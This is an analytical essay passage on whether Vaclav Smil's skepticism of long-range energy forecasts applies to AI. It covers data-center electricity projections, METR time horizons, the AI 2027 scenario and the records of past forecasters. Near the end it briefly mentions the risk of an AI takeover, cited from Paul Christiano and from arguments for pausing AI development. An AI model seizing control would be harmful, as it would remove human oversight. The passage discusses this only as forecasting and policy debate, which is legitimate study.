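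According to the summary, Smil thinks that people can estimate AI's electricity demand one or two years ahead, but that estimates for five years ahead are highly speculative. The summary also reports that the "most cited scenarios" for 2030 include about 50 GW of new generating capacity in the United States and about 100 GW worldwide. Fifty gigawatts is roughly what fifty cities of a million people each use in a rich country. You On AI presents the 50 GW as Smil's own estimate, but he was relaying other people's.

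He treats the figure as a contingency scenario and asks what could supply that much power if the demand appeared. He considers gas turbines the quickest option, because manufacturers can deliver them in sizes from a few megawatts to about a gigawatt and installation takes months. However, he doubts there is enough gas for such fast growth. Restarting closed nuclear plants would help only marginally. He classes space-based data centers with the Hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger pods in vacuum tubes.

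Smil is harshest about small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build in factories and install in groups. He had already mocked them in a December 2023 interview, Pictet's *Vaclav Smil on overhyped inventions, category errors and missed opportunities*. He recalled hearing the physicist Alvin Weinberg promote them in 1982, and said that if one had been built every time someone later said they were about to arrive, the world would have more power than it could use. The webinar summary says that supplying 50 GW with 50-megawatt reactors would take "thousands" of them. It would take 1,000, or about 1,100 allowing for maintenance and refueling. Many designs are larger, and at 300 megawatts, the upper limit of the usual definition, 167 would be enough. But Smil notes that no such reactor yet operates commercially in the West, and building even 167 by 2030 is out of the question, so his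 conclusion still holds.

He also doubts that all of the demand will materialize. In the foundation's words, part of it will be real but "a significant fraction is hype". Chips will become more efficient, but nobody knows by how much, and nobody can tell which uses of AI will last. He compares today's enthusiasm to the early years of personal computers and the internet, when people promised total transformations that turned out to be partial.

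Smil was more favorable to AI here than in the Pictet essay. Asked which uses deserve electricity first, he chose health and long-term care, where he thought AI could improve diagnosis, reduce medical errors and help run clinical trials, with measurable effects on survival. He ranked reducing food waste second, and did not want trivial applications to compete for scarce power. His main advice was to use less energy in general, for instance by insulating buildings better and driving lighter cars.

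### How earlier forecasts of computing's electricity use turned out

Smil's suspicion has a good precedent. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, and that the economy therefore required many more coal-fired power stations. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, McKibben cites Amory Lovins, who uses this example to argue that forecasts of AI's demand are just as speculative. Smil ridiculed Lovins's forecasts of renewable energy, but the two agree on this subject.

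The coal industry's figures came from a report by the analyst Mark Mills, who estimated that the internet already used 8 percent of American electricity. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation that same year and found that it overstated the internet's use about eightfold. The forecast failed partly because Mills started from a wrong estimate of current use. According to a later report from the same laboratory, data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023.

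But that later report shows why the precedent can mislead. Electricity use by American data centers tripled from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023, and much of the increase came from AI in the last few of those years. For 2028 the laboratory projected between 325 and 580 TWh. The top of that range is nearly twice the bottom, for a date only four years after publication, which supports Smil's remark that such estimates quickly become speculative. Even the low figure, though, is almost double the 2023 level.

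Data centers account for about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use, and in 2025 the International Energy Agency expected this to double by 2030, as Jason Bordoff of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy explained in a podcast. The agency projected that data centers' annual use would grow from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. The 100 GW in the webinar summary is consistent with this projection. Running continuously at full load, 100 GW of capacity would use 876 TWh a year, and at about 60 percent of full load it would use 530 TWh, which is the increase the agency projected.

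Measurements so far give little sign that the near-term forecasts were inflated, though one year of growth cannot establish what demand will be in 2030. The agency's projection implies growth of about 15 percent a year, and in 2025 data-center demand grew by 17 percent, an analyst from the agency said in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. The capacity of specialized AI data centers had more than tripled in 18 months. The analyst also said that developers will not complete every project they have announced, so Smil may still be right that the more ambitious plans contain a lot of hype.

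Forecasts of AI's electricity demand have also changed quickly. In 2023 an analysis in the journal Joule, covered in Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, projected that Nvidia would ship 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027 and that those servers would use at least 85 TWh annually, an average load of about 10 GW. Less than three years later, Smil was discussing scenarios in which the United States alone would need 50 GW of new capacity by 2030. The two numbers measure different things, but the comparison suggests that anyone who planned power stations around the 2023 estimate would have had to redo their plans.

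### No AI timeline, and little on extinction

Smil does not appear to have published an AI timeline. His phrase about "decades and generations" comes closest, but it gives no date or level of ability. He also does not appear to have written at length about whether AI could cause human extinction, though he has long been interested in global catastrophes. According to The New York Review of Books, his *Global Catastrophes and Trends* (2008) assesses the risks of what he calls "globally fatal discontinuities" over the half-century to 2050.

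Smil usually leaves AI out when he names global risks. His 2022 book divides risks with truly global impact into pandemics and rare natural catastrophes, such as a solar storm strong enough to shut down power grids. In the 2023 Pictet interview he added nuclear war and, as a slower danger, environmental change. He doesn't explain in either place why he leaves AI out. People who cite him as a skeptic about AI causing human extinction are inferring that view from his dismissal of the singularity and his general distrust of prophecies of doom.

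## Whether his case holds for forecasts of AI

Smil does not appear to have applied his argument against long-range forecasting to AI timelines, so anyone who does is extending it from energy. How well it applies to AI timelines depends on how forecasters arrive at their dates and how accurate they have been so far.

### How forecasters arrive at their dates

Many AI forecasts are based on surveys of experts. In a large survey in the autumn of 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A survey one year earlier had put the date at 2060. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for full automation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close, and the gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

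The Forecasting Research Institute's three-year panel, LEAP, repeatedly surveys the same group of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed.

Other forecasters extrapolate a measured trend, most often in the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how these are calculated. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses their average time on each task as its length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to task length. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50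 percent chance of success. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

A few forecasters write detailed scenarios. The best known is Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), which describes AI progress from 2025 through 2027 and has two alternative endings. They worked out each period from the one before, and after reaching an ending they discarded the draft and started again. The result resembles the contingency scenarios that Smil accepts, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they aimed to predict accurately. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were somewhat later.

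### Extrapolating the time horizon

Suppose that the best model has a time horizon of one hour and a forecaster wants to know when horizons will reach 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. The horizon has to double about 7.4 times. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but growth since 2024 was closer to a doubling every four months. The choice between these rates changes the forecast by almost two years:

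| Horizon doubles every | 1 hour to 40 hours | 1 hour to 167 hours | 40 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 37 months | 52 months | 14 months |
| 4 months | 21 months | 30 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 months | 19 months | 27 months | 7 months |

Part of this forecast can already be checked. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour when it came out in February 2025. From there, horizons would reach one working week in March 2028 at the slower rate and in November 2026 at the faster one. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The faster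 rate was therefore almost exactly right over 21 months, though the test is imperfect because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in the meantime.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would shift a forecast by only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

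A harder problem is deciding what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say a huge weakness of their earlier method is that nobody knows this, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) explains that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a single new model impressed him. That change was one of several that moved his median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

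### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that an AI smarter than the smartest person would exist by 2025. The critic Gary Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars that it would not, but Musk did not accept (Smith 2024, *LLMs and practical knowledge*). Both predictions fit Smil's view that enthusiasts expect too much too soon.

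Forecasts of AI's mathematical ability have failed in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt sponsored a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2022 the institute that runs LEAP held a tournament in which participants predicted, among other things, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin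 your career?* (2026).

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines do any human work | By 1985 | Not yet |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any person | By 2025 | Not by then |
| Contest, 2021: MATH score in June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Tournament, 2022: olympiad gold medal | 2035 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | 2025 |
| Survey, 2024: famous open problem solved | About 2054 | 2026, with a computer-checked proof |
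| Todd, 2025: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |

Skeptics have also made bad forecasts. Smith believes AGI is mathematically impossible, and he predicted in 2024 that AI would fail at scientific research because scientists rely on skills they cannot put into words. That prediction has already proved wrong in mathematics, at least.

Todd concludes that over the past 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He has a stake in the result, since he argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he also lists his own misses. Much of his evidence comes from benchmarks, which AI developers work hard to beat. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output,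 but they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but the gap was smaller than its critics might have expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress that year had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure that later data raised to about 75 percent. They were grading their own work, but Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

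Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, may have forecast too low and then too high within two months. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. In February a new model was measured at about 12 hours, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. By March she had decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of about a working week is well above her first forecast and well below her second.

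AI has also improved quickly at practical work. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often people judged the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It still failed on more than half of the projects, but a forecaster who called AI useless for such work in 2025 would have been out of date within about a year.

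### The dispute over past futurists

Few of these forecasts are long-range in Smil's sense, and most of those that are cannot be checked yet. The nearest substitute is the record of people who predicted technology decades ago. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how good past thinkers were at this, and warned against choosing only those who became famous for being right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky responded by assessing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he picked because science fiction readers already knew them as the "Big Three". Many of their detailed predictions were wrong, but enough of the nonobvious ones came true for Karnofsky to call the record fine. He adds that today's AI forecasters put far more work into their predictions than novelists did.

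The programmer Dan Luu disagrees. He took futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that most of their predictions were wrong or too vague to grade. By his count, only 7 percent of Ray Kurzweil's came true. Karnofsky's more favorable view of Kurzweil relied on other people's more generous grading. Luu also blames naive extrapolation of trends for the failures, although trend analysis had the best hit rate in the sample Mullins checked.

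They disagree partly about how to grade forecasts and partly about which forecasters to count, so neither result gives a reliable success rate for AI forecasts. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on its author's reading rather than a systematic count, concludes that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, often too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the social consequences. If that is right, Smil's skepticism applies much more strongly to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and what effects it will have than to forecasts of whether it can be built.

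### Where his reasons carry over

The following arguments about AI timelines apply Smil's reasons for distrusting energy forecasts to evidence that others have gathered about AI. Smil has not made these arguments himself.

Smil blames many bad forecasts on people with something to sell. The heads of AI companies need investors, and they were the group that predicted advances too early, though only slightly. Todd calculates that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. Superforecasters had nothing to sell and did worse, so a forecaster's motives are a poor guide to the size of the error.

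Shocks are a more serious problem. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but a war that cut off chip supplies or a collapse in investment could also upset the forecast. Progress has already departed from their model's predictions. In August, even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, and they now believe it is.

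Their main evidence for that speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check the estimate that shortened this timeline the most.

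Smil's warning about demonstration plants has a parallel in AI, where systems may do better on test tasks than in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at an 80 percent success rate with data from inside AI companies. Horizons estimated from the METR trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. If real horizons were 33 times shorter but grew at the same rate as the METR trend, every forecast date would slip by about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam also finds that real horizons are growing much more slowly, so the delay would be longer and keep increasing. His comparison is indirect, because he infers most of the METR figures from a general index of AI capability.

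Other tests had similar results. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

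Even capable AI may change the economy slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but expect people and organizations to set the pace of its effects. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Smil found something similar with natural gas, where producing the fuel was only part of the work. Slow adoption would delay transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on society, but would do much less to delay an AI that speeds up research inside the company that built it.

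### Where they do not

Smil treats computing as an exception to slow technological change, and AI developers can give a new model to millions of users without replacing their equipment. But AI needs data centers and power stations, which take longer to build, so his evidence about energy systems is relevant to how far AI can expand. He also expected solar power to improve slowly, and his error there is a reason not to assume that an exponential trend is about to end.

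Many of the AI forecasts that worry people most also look too few years ahead for Smil's argument to apply. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Smil's examples look 20 or 30 years ahead, and he accepts that people can estimate AI's electricity demand for a year or two. Christiano may be wrong, but the failure of a 1974 forecast for 2000 is weak evidence that he is.

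A further difficulty is that an unreliable forecast can be too early or too late. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, with a 10 percent chance that it takes less than five years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than twenty. A reader persuaded by Smil might keep ten years as the midpoint but double the spread, measured on a scale where halving the time counts as much as doubling it. The chances of waiting less than five years and more than twenty would then both rise from 10 to 26 percent, and the chance of arrival within three years would rise from about 1 percent to 13 percent. On these assumptions, a reader who accepts Smil's case would consider an imminent arrival more likely than the forecaster does.

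A skeptic who also distrusts the midpoint can discard the forecast and return to what they believed before. If they thought that technologies rarely transform society within a decade, they will expect a late date. But that belief needs its own evidence, which the failure of other people's forecasts does not provide. Forecasting errors would support a late date only if forecasts had consistently given dates that were too early, and the recent errors have mostly been dates that were too late.

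### What a no-regrets test would recommend

Smil has not worked out which AI policies would pass his no-regrets test, but others have proposed some that fit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that stay helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false. They favor gathering better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong. They also favor making society more resilient, for example by strengthening defenses against cyberattacks, which would be useful even if AI stopped improving. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Bommasani, have since called resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

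Publishing more data from inside AI companies also does well on this test. Naam, who doubts that superintelligence is close, wants companies to release the kind of figures that OpenAI has begun to publish, and he criticizes Anthropic for withholding its own. The same data would help people who think superintelligence is close, because they could check whether the speed-up that METR estimated is real. However, companies would have to give up some commercial secrecy.

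Lifland and colleagues want to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. This fails a strict no-regrets test, because a pause now would delay useful medicine and science for little benefit if dangerous AI is decades away. They could answer that waiting for certainty is also risky, because an AI takeover could not be undone. Governments could take a smaller first step, in line with Smil's contingency scenarios, by working out in advance how they would enforce a pause and what evidence would justify one, much as Shell's planners prepared for an oil shock.
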